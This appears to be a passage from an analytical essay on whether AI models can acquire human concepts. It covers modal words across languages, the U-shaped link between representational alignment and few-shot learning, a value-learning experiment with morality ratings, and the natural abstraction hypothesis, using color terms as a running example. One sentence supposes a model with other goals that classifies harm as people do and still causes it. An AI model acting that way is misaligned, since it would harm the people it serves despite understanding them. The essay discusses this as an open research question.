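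The test closest to ethics involves words such as "must" and "may". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports a study of these words in 27 languages by Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld. The six meanings studied combine possibility or necessity with evidence, rules or circumstances, so they include permission and obligation. Real languages balanced simplicity and usefulness better than artificial ones. The theory can therefore handle some abstract words, but explaining how languages divide these meanings among words does not determine which acts are obligatory.

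The study covered 27 languages, but its estimates of how often people need each meaning came from an English corpus. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that all the efficiency analyses they discuss assume the same needs for every language, and call for culture-specific estimates. A universal estimate would be especially doubtful for consent, because how often a community discusses consent depends partly on its laws and customs.

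### Whether closer alignment helps a model learn or behave safely

Even if researchers could make a model's concepts more human, the benefits are not guaranteed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out what to expect when a teacher describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it is closer to. If the learner's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction $\epsilon$ of such comparisons, each answer conveys only

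$$C = 1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. The learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers at $\epsilon = 0.1$ as with perfect agreement, and 34 times as many at 0.4. At 0.5 the answers are useless. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a learner that knows it usually disagrees can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts that medium alignment is the worst.

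Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this U-shape in 491 vision models. On photographs chosen because they fool most models, the five models most aligned with people were right 60% of the time, the five closest to average alignment 10%, and the five least aligned 31%. The theory probably does not explain the last figure, because the least aligned models likely arranged images in ways unrelated to human similarity, rather than reversing most human comparisons. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that close alignment is often enough for learning well from few examples, but not necessary.

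Later work provides more direct evidence by changing the models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that adjusting vision models to match human similarity judgments helped them learn from few examples and detect unfamiliar inputs.

Only some kinds of alignment have such benefits. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant correlation between how well vision models matched the image regions people attend to and how interpretable the models' features were. Sharing people's broad categories mattered more for interpretability than matching their judgments of fine visual detail. Exactly where green ends on a color chart is a very fine detail, so agreement about it may be a poor guide to whether people can understand the rest of a model.

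For values, Wynn and colleagues had people rate their 50 acts from 0 to 100 for morality. Simple learners then each chose acts for 1,000 rounds, with the ratings as their reward. Each learner used a language model's similarity judgments to generalize, so that a penalty for stealing candy would also steer it away from similar thefts. Learners whose similarity judgments were closer to people's earned higher ratings and chose fewer acts rated below 50, both among the 25 acts they practiced on and among 25 new ones.

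The pattern extended to other judgments, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an act is, where closer alignment brought no significant advantage on new acts. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual. The results may not carry over to other contested concepts either, because the experiment used average ratings from English-speaking Americans, which removed most disagreement before the learning began.

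The result also provides little evidence about whether a model will act on what it has learned. A model with other goals could classify harm exactly as people do and still cause it. The learner had no incentive to cause harm because its only reward was the human rating.

### Whether many learners find the same concepts

Alignment would be easier if capable systems acquired human concepts without special training. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) suggests that this may happen because the physical world has natural summaries. To predict how a gas will affect something else, for example, one usually needs to know its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis is that many kinds of learners will discover roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use.

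Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. They consider two learners that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and prove that under certain conditions one learner's variables must be a function of the other's. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. The paper does not show that any particular human concept meets these conditions.

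The color results support part of the hypothesis. Unrelated languages have color categories with similar centers, and a network trained to recognize objects developed color borders much like people's. But training on a different task made the borders less like people's, so they also depend on what a learner needs to do.

Color boundaries are evidence against the strong version, since Russian and Vietnamese speakers live in the same physical world but divide green and blue differently. If people do not all converge on one set of boundaries, there is little reason to expect AI models to do so. A reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* argues that many abstractions may be useful, but alignment becomes much easier only if there is a unique set that people and machines both find. The color grid can be divided efficiently in many ways, which suggests there is no unique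 set, at least for color words.

A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that hue is the natural concept and that the line between green and blue is a convention for dividing it. But the defender would then be giving up the part of the hypothesis that would settle where concept boundaries lie.

Evidence from other domains also suggests partial convergence. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested the related idea that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. For 1,024 captioned images, they measured how many of each image's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model were also its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model. With detailed captions the overlap exceeded 30%, compared with about 1% by chance and about 50% for two models of the same type.

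Language models with more general knowledge matched vision models better on these captions, but models better at solving math problems did not. The convergence may also come partly from people rather than the world, because people wrote the text and took most of the photographs that such models learn from. A stronger test of Wentworth's hypothesis would use learners whose data people had not selected or described.

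For harm, the most plausible version of the hypothesis is that models will learn from the world which acts cause injury, loss or distress. They would still have to learn from people how much risk of injury makes an act harmful and whose losses count. These questions are more like where to draw the line between green and blue, and people disagree about the answers.
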